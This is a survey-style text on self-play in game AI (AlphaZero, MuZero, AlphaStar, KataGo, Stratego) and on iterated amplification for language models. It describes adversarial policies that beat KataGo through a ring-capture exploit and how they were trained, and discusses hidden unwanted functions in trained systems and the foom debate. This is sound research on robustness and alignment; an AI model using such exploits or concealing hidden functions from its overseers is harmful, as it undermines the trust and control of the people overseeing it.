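On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move. A modified version, Gumbel MuZero, learned reliably with two. On a full-size board with 400 simulations per move, it did as well as the original or slightly better. Its search is guaranteed to improve on the network's own move choices only if its estimates of the moves' values are correct. If the search overrates a bad move, training will push the program towards that move.

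### Chess, shogi and a learned model

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used AlphaZero to test whether the loop needed anything specific to Go. They used the same algorithm and type of network for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and changed only the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule between games. They also allowed for draws and stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi don't have.

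AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its self-play games. It overtook the chess engine Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after 2. Training lasted about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It beat Elmo in 91.2% of games and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 61%. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so its network must have directed the search to far better candidate moves.

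AlphaZero still needed the rules inside its search to work out the position after each simulated move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, and MCTS uses these predictions as it does in AlphaZero.

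MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. Training unrolls the model for five moves from positions in real games, and adjusts it only to predict the search's move probabilities, the rewards and the eventual results. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, outscoring the previous best program in 42 of them. Its search didn't need a simulator, but it still had to play in the real environment, which served as the verifier by supplying the rewards.

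Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested what search contributed by replacing MuZero's training targets with a standard method that didn't use search. The program then learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Once trained with search, MuZero needed it less when playing Atari games. Extra simulations during play helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100, and the program played well with just one, relying on the network alone. In Go, it kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. The researchers suggest this may be because the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

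### How strength grows with computation

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network's strength rose and then levelled off. But the rating of the best network for each amount of computation rose by about 500 Elo points with every tenfold increase in computation, until play was perfect. A player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of their games. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as its opponent also has a two-thirds chance of winning.

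Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by 7, so perfect play on a 9×9 board took about 120,000 times as much computation as on a 3×3 board. The computation needed to do better than random play grew fourfold with each increase in size. There were no sudden jumps, and results on the small boards predicted those on the large ones well.

Jones also measured how far more training could reduce the search needed during play. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times more computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. Longer training therefore makes sense for a program that will play many games, while more search may use less computation overall for one that will play only a few.

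The exact rate depends on the game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) also found predictable growth in playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to get five in a row. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) gives their exponent for computation as 0.55, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, less than half of what Jones found for Hex. Neumann and Gros suggest that, if their results carried over to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have used networks up to 100 times larger and got stronger players from the same training time. They caution that the same law may not hold for those games because they are so much larger.

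More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions at larger scale, though without self-play, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained programs to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, without search. They rated the programs by comparing their scores on the same levels, as if each pair had played a match. Ratings rose by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in computation, and the ratings of small runs predicted those of runs up to 100 times larger. Average game scores were much harder to predict. In Craftax, the best network size didn't always grow with computation, and Zheng and colleagues argue that arbitrary environments needn't follow any scaling law.

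For search, Braun's chess program gives a detailed recent example. It trained from random weights for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, searching 300 to 800 positions per move. He then rated it against Stockfish 13, with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
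| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches add about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase adds only 137. A training loop with limited compute therefore has to balance the quality of its examples against their number. Braun points out that searches that use very little compute mostly repeat the network's existing choices, while very deep ones produce too few games to learn from.

### The argument over what AlphaGo Zero meant

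AlphaGo Zero revived a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist. They had debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". As Yudkowsky recalls, Hanson thought that an AI's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge and the many specialised parts that different companies would build.

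In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program got better. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory had built it. In about two years, computer Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far above human level. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He claimed that capability can rise very quickly even without an AI improving its own design. AlphaGo Zero improved its network's weights, but people designed its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout.

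Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and Go is a single narrow task. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which also outperform humans at particular jobs. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so he thought finding another one was little evidence about general AI. The complexity of the strongest broad systems would, in his view, be better evidence.

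Hanson has the stronger argument about what AlphaGo Zero could show. Its fast learning depended on exact rules, unlimited practice games and a clear winner at the end of each, and most of the economy offers none of these. By Hanson's own test, though, later language models support Yudkowsky's view of design, because one fairly simple kind of network handles a very wide range of tasks. But these models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

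## When does playing against oneself fail to produce robust strength?

The policy improvement argument applies only to the opponent a program has practised against. In some games, each new version of a program can beat the previous one without being any harder for other opponents to beat.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If the first version of a program always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a rating based only on those games would rise forever, yet the tenth version plays just like the first. Games like this are called non-transitive because strategy A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

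Picking one of these past versions at random for each game works better than relying on any single version. In the long run, the player makes each move a third of the time, and no opponent can gain an edge over that. When both players use this strategy, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching alone. In a symmetric two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average.

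Averaging the cycle gives the right answer here only because the three moves are interchangeable. Suppose a win with rock counts double. The program still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and its average is still a third each. But against that average, someone who always plays rock now gains 2 points in a third of the games and loses 1 in another third, a net gain of a third of a point per game. At equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

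### Playing against the past

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, finds that equilibrium. Each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier versions instead of only the latest. If the first version plays rock in the game with the double reward, the next three play paper, because rock still makes up much of the history. Scissors becomes worth playing only when paper makes up enough of the history. The choices settle into a repeating eight-round pattern, with four rounds of paper, two of scissors and two of rock, so the average approaches the equilibrium.

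In fictitious play, the average of a program's past strategies becomes hard to beat, but the latest version may still always play the same move and lose to anyone who guesses it. Fictitious play can also be slow when the players are neural networks, because a strong program spends much of its time beating old, weak versions of itself.

Most games mix cycles with ordinary differences in skill. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that the results between players in such a game always split into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can explain, and a cyclic part. Suppose that A beats B by an average of 0.4 points a game, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. Each player's average score against all three, counting a tie with itself, is 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. These ratings predict that A beats B by 0.1,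 B beats C by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each player beats the next by 0.3, which is why A loses to C despite having the highest rating.

Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates. When the cyclic part is large, there may be no best player, so Balduzzi and colleagues train each new player against a whole population, weighted by the Nash equilibrium among its members. Opponents that the rest of the population has made irrelevant get no weight, which avoids some of the waste in fictitious play.

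Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, measured how much cycling occurs at each skill level. They found the equilibrium of a population of players, grouped the players it uses, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. The order of the groups measures skill, and the size of each group measures cycling. Many real games have the shape of a spinning top when drawn with skill as height and cycling as width. Beginners lose in similar ways and the best players have few good options, while players in between can have many styles that beat one another in cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports this shape in more than 10,000 records of human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), and reports cycles among the saved versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

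On this view, a program needs enough varied opponents to get through the wide middle, and self-play should become more reliable near the top.

### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only what their own units can see. At intermediate skill levels, it has very many strategies with no clear best one, because an army that beats one type of opponent may lose badly to another. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play failed to produce strong players.

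Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe what DeepMind built instead. AlphaStar trained in a league of 12 learning programs, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. Their roles differed in whom they played:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played one another and past members of the league, and they met an opponent more often the more it beat them.
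- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played all past members, looking for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

An exploiter can specialise in one odd attack that works, even if it isn't good at StarCraft in general. The main agents then have to learn to stop that attack. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new attacks.

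The team tested the league's parts in smaller runs with one race on one map. Plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, and a program that split its games between itself and its past versions reached 1,540. But plain self-play lost more of its ability to beat past versions. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Fictitious self-play kept its ability to beat old opponents but reached only 1,143 Elo. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

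AlphaStar's networks started by imitating recorded human games rather than playing at random. Imitation alone put them above 84% of human players, and later training penalised them for straying far from human choices. In the smaller runs, a program trained without human data reached only 149 Elo, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft and uses them clumsily. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. AlphaStar's league could refine and combine strategies, but many of the starting points came from people.

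The full league trained for 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each learning program, and produced almost 900 players. The three main agents then played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of rated humans. Opponents therefore had no chance to study AlphaStar's habits, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games.

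### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the self-taught Go program. By the spinning-top account, KataGo should have been safe from such an opponent because it plays far above human level.

The attacker started with random weights and learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, since the aim was not to imitate KataGo. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own network. It therefore needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but did not need access to the weights. A random player would almost never beat full-strength KataGo, so the attacker first played older versions that did not search. As it improved,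 it played newer versions, and then versions that searched more.

The first attack exploited Tromp-Taylor scoring. The attacker got KataGo to pass while a few dead stones, which still count under those rules, deprived it of territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training.

In the second, more serious attack, the attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans. More search helps, but the attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Searching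 that many is impractical because it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player, but it completes a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues take this cycle as evidence against the idea that Go becomes almost entirely transitive at high skill. A sample of ordinary players would probably not reveal the cycle, because nobody would play like the attacker without a reason to expect it to work.

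People can also use the trick without computer help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

Self-play gave KataGo little training on rings of stones because both sides used the same network. If the network missed that a ring was in danger, neither side would try to capture it, so the games contained few examples that would correct the mistake. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit, but KataGo played only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

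### How well the defences worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped beating versions of KataGo that used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 searches per move, with a slightly different ring.

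Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first of the others, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained by playing 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they built a program around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network learned a local rule for deciding whether stones are safe, and that this rule failed on large rings.

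All three programs still lost to new attackers:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
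| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new gift attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit when the rule against repeating board positions stopped it from taking a stone back.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, almost stopped winning once that program searched more. Training against any one fixed attack also took little computation. But what the program learned about one ring carried over poorly to rings of a different size or with a different group inside, although humans find them all about equally easy to handle. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many the program could practise against.

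The vision transformer was also defeated, so convolutional networks are an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking may discourage exploration. They argue by elimination and didn't train a comparable Go program without self-play. They also leave open that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suggest trying populations of players, as in the AlphaStar league, but the nine rounds of attack and defence were already similar to a league with exploiters. A league would probably need far more varied exploiters to fix the problem in Go.

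### The human series win of 2026

On 5 September 2026, PC Gamer published an article headlined *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had played the match against KataGo in July with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move.

According to a Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move and ran on four consumer graphics cards. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points, and won the third by 11.5. The handicap and time limits were meant to give the two sides a roughly equal chance, according to *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course on the Go teaching site Go Magic.

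Two stones is a large advantage at this level. An AI estimate of Shin's winning chances stayed at 99% or above throughout the third game, so he started far ahead and had to keep that lead against a stronger player. He did this by avoiding fights and steadily building territory, quite unlike the ring attack.

The match therefore suggests that, under these time limits, KataGo is around two stones stronger than the best human, though three games are too few to measure the gap well. It doesn't show that a human can beat KataGo on even terms by playing good Go. The ring attack is much stronger evidence of a weakness, because it let a far weaker player win while giving KataGo nine stones.

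### Hidden information

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so a search can calculate a position's value from the moves that may follow. When players hide information from each other, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done in other situations.

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, one player secretly writes down a move and the other then answers. If a tree search choosing the first player's move lets its simulated opponent see that move, it finds that every move loses. If it assumes instead that the opponent picks each move a third of the time, every move is worth 0. Always playing rock then looks as good as mixing the three moves, but an opponent who notices will always answer with paper. The search needs to find how often to play each move, which can't be determined from the values of individual moves.

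Stratego has the same problem on a much larger scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A player may bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong, but this works only if they also advance strong pieces often enough. Strong poker programs handle bluffing by reasoning about every hand a player might hold, but Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has over 10^33 possible arrangements.

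*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego from self-play without human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. They learn together, because the arrangements determine which games the second network plays, and the results train both.

To prevent cycling, researchers damp the training. For example, suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors starts with probabilities close to a third for each move. In every round, it multiplies each move's probability by e raised to the move's average payoff against its current policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The policy circles the equilibrium and moves about 15% further away each round. If the program also moves the logarithms of its probabilities a third of the way back towards equal values after each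 update, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 23% a round. The latest policy then settles at the equilibrium, so there is no need to average over past versions.

In most games, this pull towards randomness also keeps the program slightly away from the best strategy, so Ataraxos weakens the pull and makes its updates smaller as training goes on. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too fast gave quick early gains, but the program's play then lost its variety, which limited further learning and often made the program easy to exploit.

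During play, Ataraxos also uses a belief network, which learned from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, the program samples many likely arrangements of those pieces. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from every sampled arrangement for up to 40 moves, with the movement network choosing for both sides, and averages that network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then makes one more damped update to its move probabilities and uses them to pick a move at random, because always choosing the move with the highest average would make it predictable. The search takes about 1.3 seconds.

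The main training run covered 163 million games and took a week on 16 H100 GPUs. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, which didn't reach the level of top humans, used about 30 times as many games and 500 times as much computation.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received $100 for each win on top of his fee. These conditions make the match a better test of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous games. It was still an easier test than the one KataGo failed. People had used KataGo for years before a trained attacker exposed the ring weakness, and nobody has reported training such an attacker against Ataraxos.

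The same methods also produced programs that beat top human players at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and set new records for AI in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Each program could practise in a fast, exact simulator of its game. Sokota and colleagues expect the approach to work for practical decisions when someone can build such a simulator.

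## Can answers to easier subquestions train a model to answer harder questions?

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification for questions whose answers no program can check, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. A human overseer splits the question into easier ones, which might cover costs, risks and how well each design serves particular routes. Copies of the model answer these, the overseer combines their answers, and the model then trains to give the combined answer in one step.

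Christiano's 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this with the loop in Go:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | A network that suggests moves and estimates the result | A model that answers questions directly |
| Slow system built from it | A tree search with 1,600 simulations per move | An overseer who splits a question and asks copies of the model the parts |
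| What the fast system learns to predict | The search's move probabilities and the winner | The overseer's combined answer |

In both loops, improving the fast system also makes the slow system stronger, so the training target keeps moving ahead.

The post mistakenly describes the slow system in Go as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins". AlphaGo Zero's search didn't use rollouts, which are the same thing as the playouts in earlier Go programs. Its network learned to predict the winner of the finished self-play game, which has no counterpart in iterated amplification.

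### A test on five small tasks

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the method with a small neural network that started with random answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The overseer answers sample questions with the model's help, asking it one subquestion after another. The program records every subquestion and the final answer.
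2. A second network trains on these records to imitate the overseer, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator takes the overseer's place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, without seeing the subquestions.

The imitator saves the overseer's time. It has to keep learning throughout, because the model's answers change and the overseer responds to them differently.

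At first the model's answers are useless, but the overseer can answer the simplest questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then answer questions that split into simple ones, the model learns those too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. Each training example involves only one level of splitting. The finished model answers in one step and may use a method very different from the overseer's.

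For example, one of the five tasks is to find where repeated steps of a permutation lead. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose it sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 3. The overseer can look up single steps, so it can find without the model's help that two steps lead from 1 to 2. Once the model has learned to answer two-step questions, the overseer can find where four steps lead from 1 by asking two of them. The first takes 1 to 2 and the second takes 2 to 3. After six doublings, the questions cover 64 steps, and the overseer can answer one by asking the model two 32-step questions instead of looking up 64 single steps.

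A hand-written program played the overseer in all five tasks:

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does an item end up after k steps? | Ask twice about half as many steps, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
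| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |

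For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than this supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. If people had to supply the examples, that difference could decide whether training was affordable. But amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers.

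Like the other method, amplification needed a curriculum that ordered problems from easy to hard. Training started with problems of size 8, and the size increased each time the network reached 85% accuracy, up to 64.

The setup also removed most of the difficulties a human overseer would face. Whenever the program asked for a basic fact, such as one step of a permutation, it received the correct answer. Its rules for splitting questions were sound, and the researchers had chosen training questions that covered every subquestion it might ask. The experiment shows that a network can learn from its own improving answers without training becoming unstable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

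### How errors add up

Suppose that each of the 64 lookups in the permutation task were right only 99% of the time. One mistake sends the rest of the path to the wrong place, so the chance of a correct result is 0.99^64, or about 53%. Learning by doubling doesn't avoid this if the model copies its errors from one level to the next:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
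| Correct answers | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

For 64 steps to come out right 99% of the time, each lookup would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

Voting could help. If three copies answered every lookup, the majority decided, and the copies made independent mistakes, the result after 64 steps would be right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

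Checking each part works better where possible. In the shortest-path task, the program tests whether the suggested first point is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it isn't.

The 2018 experiment mostly avoided the problem by making the lower levels very accurate. Lookups were always right, and accuracy on two- and three-step questions soon approached 100%. Each further level was only slightly less accurate than the one below it. Distillation can in principle remove scattered errors, since a network that has learned the general rule won't reproduce random exceptions to it. But the network will still learn any mistake the amplified system makes consistently. In this experiment, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied.

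### Nothing like winning a game

AlphaGo Zero's network also learns from its own mistakes, but the results of finished games correct it. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, and that iterated amplification has no such signal. Someone replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiment.

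Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation he co-founded. The piece includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a Go network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump to the state the first would reach after 100 rounds, and then continues from there. If the original network stops improving at some point, so will its successors, and there is no outside measure of whether they are getting better or worse at Go.

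Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each works for only a short time.

A recent method for language models comes close to Yudkowsky's example. In *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026), a model revises its own answers and trains to give the revised version on the first attempt. It has no correct answers to learn from and doesn't split problems into parts. According to a theorem in the paper, after n perfect updates the model's first attempt matches what the original model would have written on attempt n + 1. Training therefore saves the time spent on revision, but if the original model's revisions settle on a wrong answer, the trained model will only reach that answer sooner.

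### Do hard questions split into easier ones?

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into many small pieces, each handled by someone who doesn't need to understand the whole. Yudkowsky doubts that this works for problems that require new concepts. He imagines workers who each live for one day, start knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. The workers could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but then the reasoning would come from the program, and none of the workers would understand it.

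Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky could settle this by finding simple tasks on which they would make different predictions, and testing them. Christiano and colleagues also argue that splitting a question among copies of a model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answers can still serve as a training target. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no conflicting interests to manage. But a small advantage is useful only if distillation preserves most of it, and splitting has to keep helping as the questions get harder.

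Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied factored cognition with human participants. In one series of experiments, programmers worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person, who had to continue from those notes alone. These early trials did not settle how much ability is lost when nobody sees the whole problem.

### Does distillation preserve the overseer's aims?

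Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to build capable systems that still do what people want, so it has to do more than produce correct answers. Yudkowsky objects that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If good people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness doesn't influence what the computation does. Christiano says his argument doesn't assume that well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole. He thinks bad aims result from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hopes to build weak agents without those kinds of optimisation and combine the agents without introducing any.

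The training step raises a separate problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Tests can confirm that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would not add hidden functions like this. But Yudkowsky thinks imitating a person perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him.

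Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He relies on a smarter overseer that can examine how the weaker model reached its decisions, and on methods for finding situations where the model would behave badly. He calls both hard problems, and says that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The 2018 experiment provides no evidence on this disagreement, because its networks only answered questions about permutations, graphs and functions.

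### Language models that split their own problems

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this loop on language models. In most of them, the model splits the problems itself, which removes the need for a human overseer. Most also use a program to check the final answer, which reintroduces an outside signal. These experiments can therefore show whether a model learns to split problems well, but not whether it can learn to answer questions that nobody can check.

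In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the model wrote four sets of at least three subproblems. It then made eight attempts with each set, working through the subproblems in order before the original problem. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right, with no check on its answers to the subproblems. A set of subproblems generally earned a reward if at least one of its eight attempts succeeded.

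The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The comparison models trained with standard step-by-step reasoning, without first writing subproblems.

| Model | Step by step | With subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 37.5% | 46.1% |
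| Qwen3-4B after longer training on hard problems | 49.9% | 51.3% |

Splitting problems into subproblems made both models worse until they were trained to do it. After that it helped, but Qwen3-4B's 8.6-point gain over ordinary training is misleading, because ordinary training had made that model worse than it was at the start. With longer training on hard problems, the gain shrank to 1.4 points, though it was larger on pass@32 (81.6% against 76.9%). Liang and colleagues also found that they had to require the model to write a minimum number of subproblems. Without that rule, it gradually stopped writing useful ones and went back to solving each problem directly.

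Their model still splits problems when it answers. Chen, Qin and colleagues came closer to Christiano's distillation step in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained one copy of a model to write subquestions and another to solve problems. When the solver did badly on a problem, it tried again with the subquestions as hints. They then trained it on its successful solutions with the hints removed, so that it would learn to find such solutions without hints.

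Qwen2.5-7B averaged 26.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks with this method and 23.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Doubling the number of attempts in ordinary training didn't help. Removing the hints was essential. On four of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 35.4%, compared with 31.0% when the hints stayed in and 30.4% when training never included them.

These hints, about two per problem, were quite vague. For a question about how many students belonged to two clubs, the model wrote one hint about how to apply "principles of set theory". The hints suggest an approach more than they split the problem into parts, so the result is only weak evidence that answers to separate parts can teach a model to answer the whole.

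### Rewarding the parts

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hand subtasks to copies of itself, which could hand smaller subtasks to further copies. Each copy earned a reward for its own subtask. In one test, the model had to make an item, sometimes after first making its ingredients from other ingredients. After training only on recipes four to six levels deep, it succeeded 88% of the time on recipes seven to nine levels deep, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. On the hard recipes that both solved, it took nearly three times as many steps, so some of the advantage may come from extra computation. It still finished sooner because many of the copies worked at the same time.

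A program could check every subtask in the crafting test. In a shorter run on the medium recipes, the model reached 89% when each copy was rewarded for its own result, and 79% when all the copies shared the reward for the final item. For web-search questions, another language model judged the subtasks. The recursive model answered 20 of 50 test questions, compared with 12 for the single model, but it took about 18 times as long on questions that both answered.

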